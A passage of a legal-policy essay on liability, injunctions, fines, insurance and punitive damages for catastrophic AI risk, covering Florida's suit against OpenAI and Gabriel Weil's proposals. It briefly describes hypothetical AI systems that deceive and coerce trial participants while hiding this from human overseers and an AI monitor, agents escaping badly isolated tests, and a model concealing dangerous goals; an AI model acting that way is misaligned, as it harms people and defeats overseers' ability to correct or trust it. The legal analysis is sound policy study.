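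Judges are more willing to issue an order that is specific and costs the defendant little. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that one man's ChatGPT account stay locked until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. His former girlfriend had said he would use it to plan violence against her. OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order cost the company almost nothing, whereas an order to stop a research programme could cost billions of dollars.

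An injunction also cannot stop a test that has already finished. The claimant would have to show that the developer is likely to run a similar test, and outsiders rarely know what tests a developer is planning.

### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the right to use a road or breathe clean air. Public officials can sue to end it. A private person can normally sue only if they have suffered a different kind of harm from everyone else, such as a haulier whose lorry was wrecked by an illegal roadblock. The court can order the defendant to remove the nuisance or pay for its removal.

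Creating a danger can be a public nuisance even before it causes harm. In *R v. Lister* (1857), an English court upheld the convictions of two men who had stored large amounts of naphtha, a highly flammable liquid, in a London warehouse near houses, although the naphtha had not caught fire. A prosecutor could compare the naphtha to a powerful AI hacking agent on a badly isolated network.

The developer would reply that a company's right to keep intruders out of its servers is private, and that many private rights do not together make a public right. In *City of Chicago v. Beretta* (2004), the Illinois Supreme Court was reluctant to recognise a public right to be free from the threat of gun crime. But a threat to a whole region's hospitals or electricity looks more like a traditional public nuisance than a threat to one company's files does.

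Critics say public nuisance lets judges regulate whole industries. In 2019 an Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million towards ending the state's opioid crisis. Oklahoma's highest court reversed the decision in 2021, partly because it thought such a broad version of nuisance law would have no clear limit and would leave judges making policy. In 2017, however, a California appeals court upheld an order requiring former lead paint manufacturers to pay to remove paint from older homes, because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous.

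The criticism is weaker when a state asks a judge to order one company to disconnect a test network, because the judge can understand that problem and check whether the company has fixed it. It is much stronger when a state asks the judge to decide how a company should develop AI models, because that decision affects competitors and users who are not in court.

### Florida v. OpenAI

Florida has asked for something close to the second kind of order. Its Attorney General, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts, including negligence, defective design and public nuisance. It mainly concerns harm ChatGPT allegedly did to users, such as by encouraging suicide or advising on violence, so the original lawsuit was not about risk alone. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Mealey's,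 *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction. It would stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, although some headlines described it as a request to halt development. The injunction would also bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT and stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged, as Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe*.

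The request about new models relies heavily on risk. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that the motion cites the Hugging Face break-in, attempted hacks of US government websites, and a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Most of the incidents investigated by then were not known to have caused real-world harm.

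Florida has two advantages over a private claimant. Like California's Attorney General, Uthmeier can sue without having suffered an injury, and a Florida appeals court has presumed irreparable harm when the state enforces its consumer protection law. In its motion, the state also cites OpenAI's calls for regulation to support its case: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." OpenAI had recently paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The pause makes it harder for the company to argue that a similar order would be ruinous, but it also makes the order less urgent.

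The main weakness is that the complaint and the motion do not match well. A temporary injunction is supposed to protect what the claimant could win at trial. The Florida Attorney General asked the court to find that the "marketing, promotion, sale, and distribution of ChatGPT in Florida" is a public nuisance, but did not include development. The consumer protection law covers "trade or commerce", which includes advertising, providing and distributing a product or service. An internal test in California is hard to fit into that definition if no consumer uses the model.

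Florida could reply that the complaint also accuses OpenAI of offering a product without adequate safety testing, so the court should be able to require independent checks on the next version. This is a good argument for an order against releasing an unchecked model in Florida, but a weaker one for an order against developing it. The court would also have to describe in reasonable detail what OpenAI may not do. The phrase "independent guardrails" does not specify who would choose the third party, what the third party would check, or whether it could veto a training run.

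OpenAI's spokesperson said the company wants policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company". This resembles the general criticism of public nuisance, although Florida can answer that no such federal policies exist yet. In mid-November 2026, Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) still listed the motion as under deliberation.

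### Fines without a victim

Florida is also seeking civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law. A state can collect such a penalty without proving how much any person lost.

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois go further, because a developer can violate them without endangering anyone, by failing to publish a document, missing a reporting deadline or departing from its own safety framework. If the developer in the example had promised to isolate tests that could cause a catastrophe, a state could fine it for breaking that promise even though the test caused no harm, but the state might have no case if the developer had made no relevant promise.

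The fines are also small compared with the risk. New York's $1 million maximum for a first violation is 1% of the $100 million of expected harm in the example. If the state discovered one violation in ten, the developer's expected fine would be at most $100,000. A company that cared only about fines would not spend $2 million on isolation to avoid that fine. Fines are better suited to enforcing duties that cost little to meet, such as reporting an incident on time.

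English law can punish an employer for creating a risk even if no one is hurt. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people who are not their employees, as far as is reasonably practicable, from risks to their health or safety that arise from the business. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the Science Museum's conviction over a cooling system that contained the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease. Prosecutors did not have to prove that any bacteria had reached the street. An AI developer in London that endangered hospital patients with a badly isolated test could face the same charge and an unlimited fine. The Act would not cover a test that endangered only data. The main US federal law on workplace safety protects workers, not the public.

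Many US states make it a crime to recklessly put other people at substantial risk of death or serious injury. An internal memo estimating a one-in-1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths would be strong evidence that someone at the developer knew of the risk. A defendant would probably argue that such a low probability is not a "substantial" risk.

### What the Federal Trade Commission can reach

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. If a developer falsely told customers that it always isolated its tests of AI agents' hacking abilities, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive even if no agent had ever escaped.

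A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The FTC can therefore act before an injury occurs, but the agency and the courts have disagreed about what "likely to cause" means. At LabMD, a medical testing company, file-sharing software had exposed the records of about 9,300 patients, but there was no proof that anyone had misused them. The FTC said in 2016 that a practice could be unfair even when the probability of injury was low, if the possible injury was large. The Eleventh Circuit doubted that "likely" could cover a low probability. It set aside the FTC's order in 2018 for a different reason. The order required reasonable security without telling LabMD what to do or stop doing.

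In a case about a dangerous AI test, the FTC would likewise have to show that the test was likely to injure consumers, such as patients whose records an escaped agent might copy, and write an order specific enough for a court to enforce.

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The investigation could be valuable even if it never leads to a case, because the FTC can obtain internal documents that outsiders who have not been injured cannot.

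The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It can order the company to change its practices, often under outside supervision for 20 years, and seek more than $50,000 for each later violation of the order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of breaking a 2012 privacy order. If the inquiry leads to orders against AI developers, the threat of a penalty for the next escape may affect their testing more than the state laws.

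### Responsibility between states

If an American company's AI agent enters a foreign government's computers, that government might also complain to the United States. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, finished its articles on state responsibility in 2001. Under them, a private company's act normally counts as the state's act only if the state directed, controlled or adopted it. The foreign government would therefore have to argue that the United States failed to supervise the company properly.

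The Commission's other articles concern hazardous activities that could cause significant harm across a border. A state must take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm or minimise the risk. It should have the risk assessed, notify the states likely to be affected and require operators to get permission. The articles define risk to include a low probability of disastrous harm, so they could cover the one-in-1,000 test if it endangered hospitals abroad. They are not a treaty, but international courts treat the basic duty to prevent such harm as binding.

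The standard is due diligence, which means the care that a well-run government would take given the danger. A state that takes such care is not in breach merely because harm occurs, but a state can be in breach even if no harm occurs. In 2015 the International Court of Justice found that Costa Rica had broken international law by building a road along the Nicaraguan border without first assessing its environmental effects, although Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. The court issued a declaration of the breach but awarded Nicaragua no compensation.

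The 1972 Space Liability Convention has a stricter rule for damage on the ground.

| | Duty to prevent cross-border harm | Space Liability Convention, for damage on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Does reasonable care excuse the state? | Yes | No |
| Must there be damage? | Not always; failing to assess a risk can be a breach | Yes: death, injury, or loss of or damage to property |
| Is the state liable for a private company's accident? | Only if the state failed to take due care | Yes, if it is a launching state |

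If Australia relied on the duty to prevent harm after an OpenAI agent breached its Medicare data portal, it would have to show that the United States should have more closely supervised the kind of testing that led to the breach. This would be easier to show for a later breach than for one in June because of the disclosures since July. Australia would also have to show a risk of *significant* harm, and the articles cover only harm through an activity's "physical consequences", which may exclude the copying of data. The United States could also argue that governments have described the duty to stop harmful cyber activity from their territory as a voluntary norm.

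If a treaty like the Space Liability Convention covered AI agents, Australia would not need to show that American supervision was poor, but it would still need to prove damage. The closest precedent is Canada's claim over the Soviet satellite *Cosmos 954*, which scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978. Canada claimed about C$6 million, mostly for finding and removing the debris, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1981 to pay C$3 million. A government that searches its systems after an intrusion incurs a similar expense, so an AI treaty would need to specify whether investigation costs count as damage.

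## Losses too large for the developer to pay

Canada settled its satellite claim with a government that could easily pay, but the victims of a mass outage would be suing a company, which could owe far more than it owns. Kahn cites an Axios report that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have privately planned for the backlash to a catastrophic incident, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or power and water.

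### Why deterrence stops at bankruptcy

Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion. An accident that does $50 billion of damage costs it everything, and so does an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. Nobody can collect the other $950 billion, so the developer has no financial reason to prefer the smaller accident. Lawyers call this the *judgment-proof problem*.

The problem weakens the incentive to make accidents less likely, and it can remove the incentive to make them smaller. Suppose the developer's research agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion outage. The expected loss is $1 billion for outsiders but only $50 million for the developer, which can lose at most $50 billion. A precaution that halves the chance of an outage is worth $500 million to outsiders and $25 million to the developer. A precaution that limits the outage to $100 billion is worth $900 million to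 outsiders and nothing to the developer, which would be bankrupt either way.

When a developer can't pay for the full loss, strict liability gives it slightly less incentive to take care than negligence does. In Ramakrishnan's example of a possible $200 billion loss, moving from the advanced safety regime to the comprehensive one costs an extra $150 million and cuts the probability of the loss from 0.5% to 0.1%. Under strict liability, the move saves the developer money only if it could pay at least $37.5 billion in damages. Under negligence, a developer with the comprehensive regime has taken reasonable care and owes nothing, so the move is worthwhile for any developer that could pay at least $30 billion. This advantage depends on courts correctly deciding that reasonable care requires the comprehensive regime.

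A company's valuation can also greatly overstate what victims could collect. Investors value AI companies mainly for their future profits, which a disaster could quickly wipe out.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, the chatbot company that Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, is a small real-world example. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. When it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, it had assets of between $50 million and $100 million, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), and debts of more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

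High costs contributed more than lawsuits to Character.AI's bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a filing that attributes the bankruptcy to high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The company spent $56.1 million on computing power in the first eight months of 2026, and by August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

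Character.AI had already agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's. A family with an unpaid claim now has to compete with the company's other creditors. In a US bankruptcy, secured lenders and the professionals who run the case usually get paid before people the company has injured. The company is also asking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A buyer on those terms generally does not take on the old lawsuits, so the families would have to seek payment from the proceeds of the sale.

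Those proceeds are modest. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the winning bidder offered $24.7 million in cash, plus other consideration, for the app and continuing business. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the technology. A judge was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December. If, say, $20 million were left for ordinary creditors with claims totalling $100 million, a family owed $10 million would receive $2 million. The family might recover more from an insurer or another defendant, such as Google.

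### Weil's punitive damages

Weil proposes that when an AI system causes an accident its developer can afford to pay for, the developer should also pay for the catastrophic risk the system posed. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human overseers and the AI system monitoring it. The drug injures 100 participants. Weil argues that the people who deployed the system were lucky, because a system willing to deceive its overseers might have waited for a chance to do something much worse. He would have the jury award punitive damages for that larger risk, in addition to compensation for the injuries.

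Suppose a project has a 1% chance of causing a $10 million accident and a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $10 million per project. A court can charge the developer for this risk only when the smaller accident happens, on average once in every 100 projects. It should therefore divide the $10 million by 1% and award $1 billion in punitive damages after each accident. A developer that ran 100 such projects would then pay an average of $1 billion in punitive damages, which equals the expected catastrophic loss from those projects.

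In Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024), the general formula for one claimant's punitive damages is:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

*N* is the expected loss that nobody could pay for, here $10 million. *C*ₚ is the claimant's loss, also $10 million, and *C*ₜ is the total expected loss from accidents that the developer could pay for. If there is a 1% chance of a $10 million accident, *C*ₜ is $100,000. *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) is therefore $1 billion.

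The last fraction adjusts for how closely the accident is related to the catastrophe. *E*ₚ is an elasticity, which equals 1 if precautions that halve the risk of the claimant's injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and is lower if they reduce the risk of catastrophe by less. *E*ₐ is the average elasticity for all the accidents the developer could pay for. Suppose half of these accidents involve an agent deceiving its overseers, with an elasticity of 1, and half involve an agent misreading a number, with an elasticity of 0.2. The average is 0.6, so the formula gives about $1.67 billion for an accident involving deception and $330 million for one involving a misread number.

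Weil defines *C*ₜ as expected harm, but he also says that estimating it means finding out how much harm the system has actually done. If *C*ₜ were the actual $10 million, the punitive damages in the example would be only $10 million, and the developer would pay for just 1% of the catastrophic risk on average. His figures for the clinical trial have the same problem. He multiplies a 0.2% chance of catastrophe by a $1 trillion loss to get $2 billion, then divides that among the 100 participants to get $20 million each. These damages would cover the whole risk only if the deployment were certain to cause a smaller accident. Courts would have to use expected harm to make developers pay for all the risk they create.

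### Recklessness, ratios and juries

US courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, but Weil would also allow them for ordinary negligence and under strict liability. He acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) that there is no precedent for basing them on risks that never materialised. The nearest support may be *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the US Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a loss of $19,000. Several justices considered the harm the defendant would have done if its scheme had succeeded. However, that case involved a deliberate attempt to cheat the claimant rather than an accident.

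The Constitution also limits the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court overturned a punitive award of $145 million that accompanied $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards with a ratio of ten to one or more would be constitutional. The ratio in the worked example is 100 to one. If a court limited it to nine to one, the developer would pay $90 million in punitive damages per accident, which averages $900,000 per project. The catastrophic risk from each project is worth $10 million.

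A later case, *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), may be a bigger obstacle. The Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people who are not part of the lawsuit. Most potential victims of a catastrophe would not be part of a lawsuit over the smaller accident.

Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the changes he wants. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 podcast interview, he says a state could abolish the recklessness requirement by statute. The statute would also warn developers in advance, which might answer much of the Supreme Court's concern about fair notice. He admits that when US legislatures change tort law, they almost always limit liability. But he thinks making developers pay for the risks they create could look moderate if politicians were seriously considering a ban on advanced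 AI.

Even if developers have fair notice, the objection about people outside the lawsuit remains. A legislature might avoid that objection by having developers pay the charge to the state, which would also avoid giving $1 billion to people who lost $10 million. Weil suggests putting part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. The state would still have to defend its figures, because the Constitution forbids excessive fines.

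Juries would also have to estimate very small probabilities. In the worked example, an expert who put the chance of catastrophe at one in 10,000 would arrive at punitive damages of $100 billion, while one who put it at one in 100 million would arrive at $10 million. Weil suggests building an estimate from tests of the model. If there is a 1% chance that a model could carry out a particular kind of attack, and a one-in-10,000 chance that it would do so if it could, the combined probability is one in a million. Adding up the probabilities of such scenarios gives a minimum estimate, since the testers will have missed some. The jury should estimate the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it before the accident, which is hard to do after hearing how the system failed.

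Weil has two replies to doubts about juries. The first is that any policy for reducing catastrophic risk depends on such estimates, and a regulator has to make them before there is an accident to learn from. This is a good answer to people who prefer detailed regulation. His second reply is that individual awards can be wrong as long as they are right on average, but that works only if the developer can pay the large ones. If juries awarded $100 billion in one case out of 100 and nothing in the rest, the average award would be $1 billion, but a developer worth $50 billion would pay only $500 million on average.

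### Catastrophes without smaller accidents

Weil's scheme depends on small accidents being much more common than catastrophes. He says that with 1,000 "warning shots" for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover losses up to 1,000 times the maximum insurable loss, but only ten times that maximum with ten warning shots (Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*). The table applies this to a developer worth $50 billion, still assuming a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe.

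| Chance of a small accident per project | Small accidents per catastrophe | Punitive damages needed per accident | Average payment per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | $10 billion | $10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | $100 billion | $5 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | $1 trillion | $500,000 |

The scheme charges for the full risk as long as small accidents happen in at least one in 5,000 projects. If they are rarer, the developer cannot pay the award, and the judgment-proof problem returns.

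This also matters for the objection that developers would prevent only the small accidents. Weil replies that his formula gives them little reason to do so. If a developer cut the chance of a small accident from 1% to 0.5% without making a catastrophe less likely, the award per accident would double to $2 billion, so its average punitive damages would still be $10 million per project. The reply fails if the developer can make small accidents very rare. In the table, cutting their frequency from one in 100 to one in 100,000 reduces the average payment by 95%, though the catastrophe is just as likely. The scheme could also make a developer more eager to hide small accidents, adding to the incentive not to investigate them.

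Weil concedes that his scheme would not deter catastrophes that are unlikely to come with smaller accidents. One example might be a model that could hide dangerous goals until it could act on them. He says that if there were strong reasons to expect few warnings, governments might need to approve models before release, as they do with medicines. He adds that the scheme could work even if no accidents happened, if developers expected them and acted accordingly.

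The scheme also requires someone who can sue. The break-ins of 2026 look like the warnings Weil has in mind, but a court can normally award punitive damages only in addition to compensation, and Hugging Face might not be able to recover its economic losses. A legislature that adopted the scheme would therefore need to let victims claim the cost of investigating an intrusion.

### The nuclear model

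Nuclear power raised a similar problem in the 1950s. Private insurers offered reactor operators at most $60 million of cover, far less than a serious accident could cost, and companies did not want to build reactors that might bankrupt them. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which originally added $500 million of government money and capped liability at the combined $560 million.

- **Channelling.** The operator's insurance covers anyone legally responsible for the accident, including the company that designed the reactor, so victims can claim from one source. After a serious release of radiation, operators also give up most of their defences, and victims do not have to prove carelessness.
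- **Compulsory insurance.** The operator of a large plant must carry about $500 million of private insurance for each site.
- **A shared pool.** If the damage exceeds that amount, the operators of all large reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor.
- **A cap.** Liability ends when this money runs out, at roughly $16 billion. Congress has promised to consider further help for victims, but not to pay them in full.

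The Price-Anderson Act caps liability for nuclear accidents. With 95 reactors in the industry's shared pool, a $10 billion accident would cost the plant's insurers $500 million and the operators $100 million per reactor. After a $100 billion accident, victims would share about $16 billion unless Congress gave them more. The Supreme Court upheld the Act's liability cap in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978).

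Japan also makes a nuclear plant's operator alone liable, without proof of fault, but does not cap the liability. Tepco, which owned the Fukushima plant, therefore faced unlimited liability after the 2011 disaster but could not afford the compensation. The government lent it money and took control of the company.

Weil thinks a cap makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims, but not if the aim is to prevent catastrophes. He argues that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, but don't know how to do the same for the most capable AI systems. He is right about a low cap. A $16 billion cap would spare a developer worth $50 billion from losing the other $34 billion, and weaken its incentives accordingly. But a $50 billion cap would barely reduce deterrence, because victims could not collect more than that anyway.

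The pool also gives each operator a reason to care how the others run their reactors, because they all pay for one another's accidents. Weil's objection does not address this advantage. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US operators set up an institute that inspects their plants and shares lessons from mistakes. AI developers might similarly examine one another's test networks if an escape from one could cost them all billions. However, there are far fewer leading AI developers than reactors, and their losses could coincide, since a disaster that bankrupted one company might make investors abandon the others just when those companies had to pay into the pool.

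### Trout's proposal and when insurance reduces risk

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, by Cristian Trout, proposes a version of the nuclear model for AI. The developer's liability for events that caused catastrophic losses, or easily could have, would be strict, capped, and exclusive (victims could not sue anyone else). The developer would also have to carry insurance for these events. Even with a cap, the developer would have to pay a large sum, unlike under a safe harbour that removes liability altogether.

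Exclusive liability would help the families in the stolen-model case, because they would not have to work out whether the developer, the cloud provider or an outside tester had let the thief in. Those companies also would not each have to insure against the same disaster. The drawback is that a cloud provider with poor security would no longer risk being sued, so the developer would have to demand better security in its contract. That would be much harder in the modified-model case, because the developer has no contract with most of the people who download its weights.

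Compulsory insurance can correct the judgment-proof problem, but only if the insurer takes into account how careful the developer is. Suppose a developer worth $1 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion accident, and could halve that chance by spending $20 million a year.

| Developer's position | Yearly expected cost without the precaution | Yearly expected cost with it, before paying for it | Does it buy the precaution? |
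|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $10 million | $5 million | No |
| Full insurance, with a premium that reflects its precautions | $100 million | $50 million | Yes |
| Full insurance, with the same premium either way | $100 million | $100 million | No |

Insurance can leave the public worse off than no insurance if the insurer ignores precautions. If the precaution cost $3 million, the uninsured developer would buy it, but a fully insured one paying a fixed premium would not. Economists call this loss of incentive *moral hazard*.

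*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets out when insurers are likely to reduce harm overall. There must first be a problem for them to correct, such as a company that cannot pay for the damage it might cause, expects a government bailout, or has overconfident managers. Insurers can help most with catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, because customers already punish companies for ordinary product failures. Insurers must then overcome moral hazard, for example by inspecting companies, charging careless ones more or refusing to cover them. They are less likely to do this if they underprice risk to win market share or accept a completed checklist as proof of safety.

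He therefore opposes requiring developers to insure against every kind of AI harm, and prefers a requirement that covers only catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies usually exclude. Ideally, a single specialised insurer would cover a few major developers, who would own it jointly as a *mutual*. Each would then have a direct financial interest in how safe the others were. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned, since the risk would stay with that developer. He expects none of this to happen unless governments intervene.

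Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although he says it did not fund the research. A single insurer would have great power over which developers could operate. If the developers owned it, they might use that power to keep out new competitors.

The size of the insurance market also limits how much cover a developer can buy. Weil said in the AXRP interview that existing policies reach a maximum of around $10 billion. That would compensate for about 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. A policy of that size would raise the largest payable loss from $1 billion to $11 billion for a developer worth $1 billion, but only from $50 billion to $60 billion for one worth $50 billion. In the second case, the public would benefit more from the insurer's inspections and pricing than from the extra money. Weil would base the required cover on how dangerous a model could be. A developer could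 not proceed unless it persuaded an insurer to provide that cover or had enough capital of its own, which could amount to a ban on the most dangerous models.

### Why liability alone is not enough

An economic model of AI-powered products by Chen et al. partly supports Weil. They find that making companies pay more than the actual harm for ordinary losses can increase social welfare, even if it reduces spending on research and development, because it discourages companies from giving AI systems too much autonomy. A well-designed liability rule can also lead to efficient decisions about research that reduces an AI system's general risk.

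For research aimed specifically at extreme risks, however, they find that no liability rule is fully efficient and that regulation limiting the extreme risk can do better. The worked example suggests one reason. Suppose a developer could spend $2 million on research that halved the chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe but did not affect ordinary accidents. This would save $5 million in expected losses. If courts based punitive damages only on the ordinary accident, the research would not reduce what the developer owed, so the developer would not do it. Weil's formula would halve the punitive damages, but only if a jury could tell that the research had worked.

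A regulator could require such a precaution without estimating the cost of the catastrophe. For example, to prevent a mass outage, it could forbid the developer to let an internal research agent change software on more than a few outside systems at once. The developer would have to obey even if it could never pay for such an outage.
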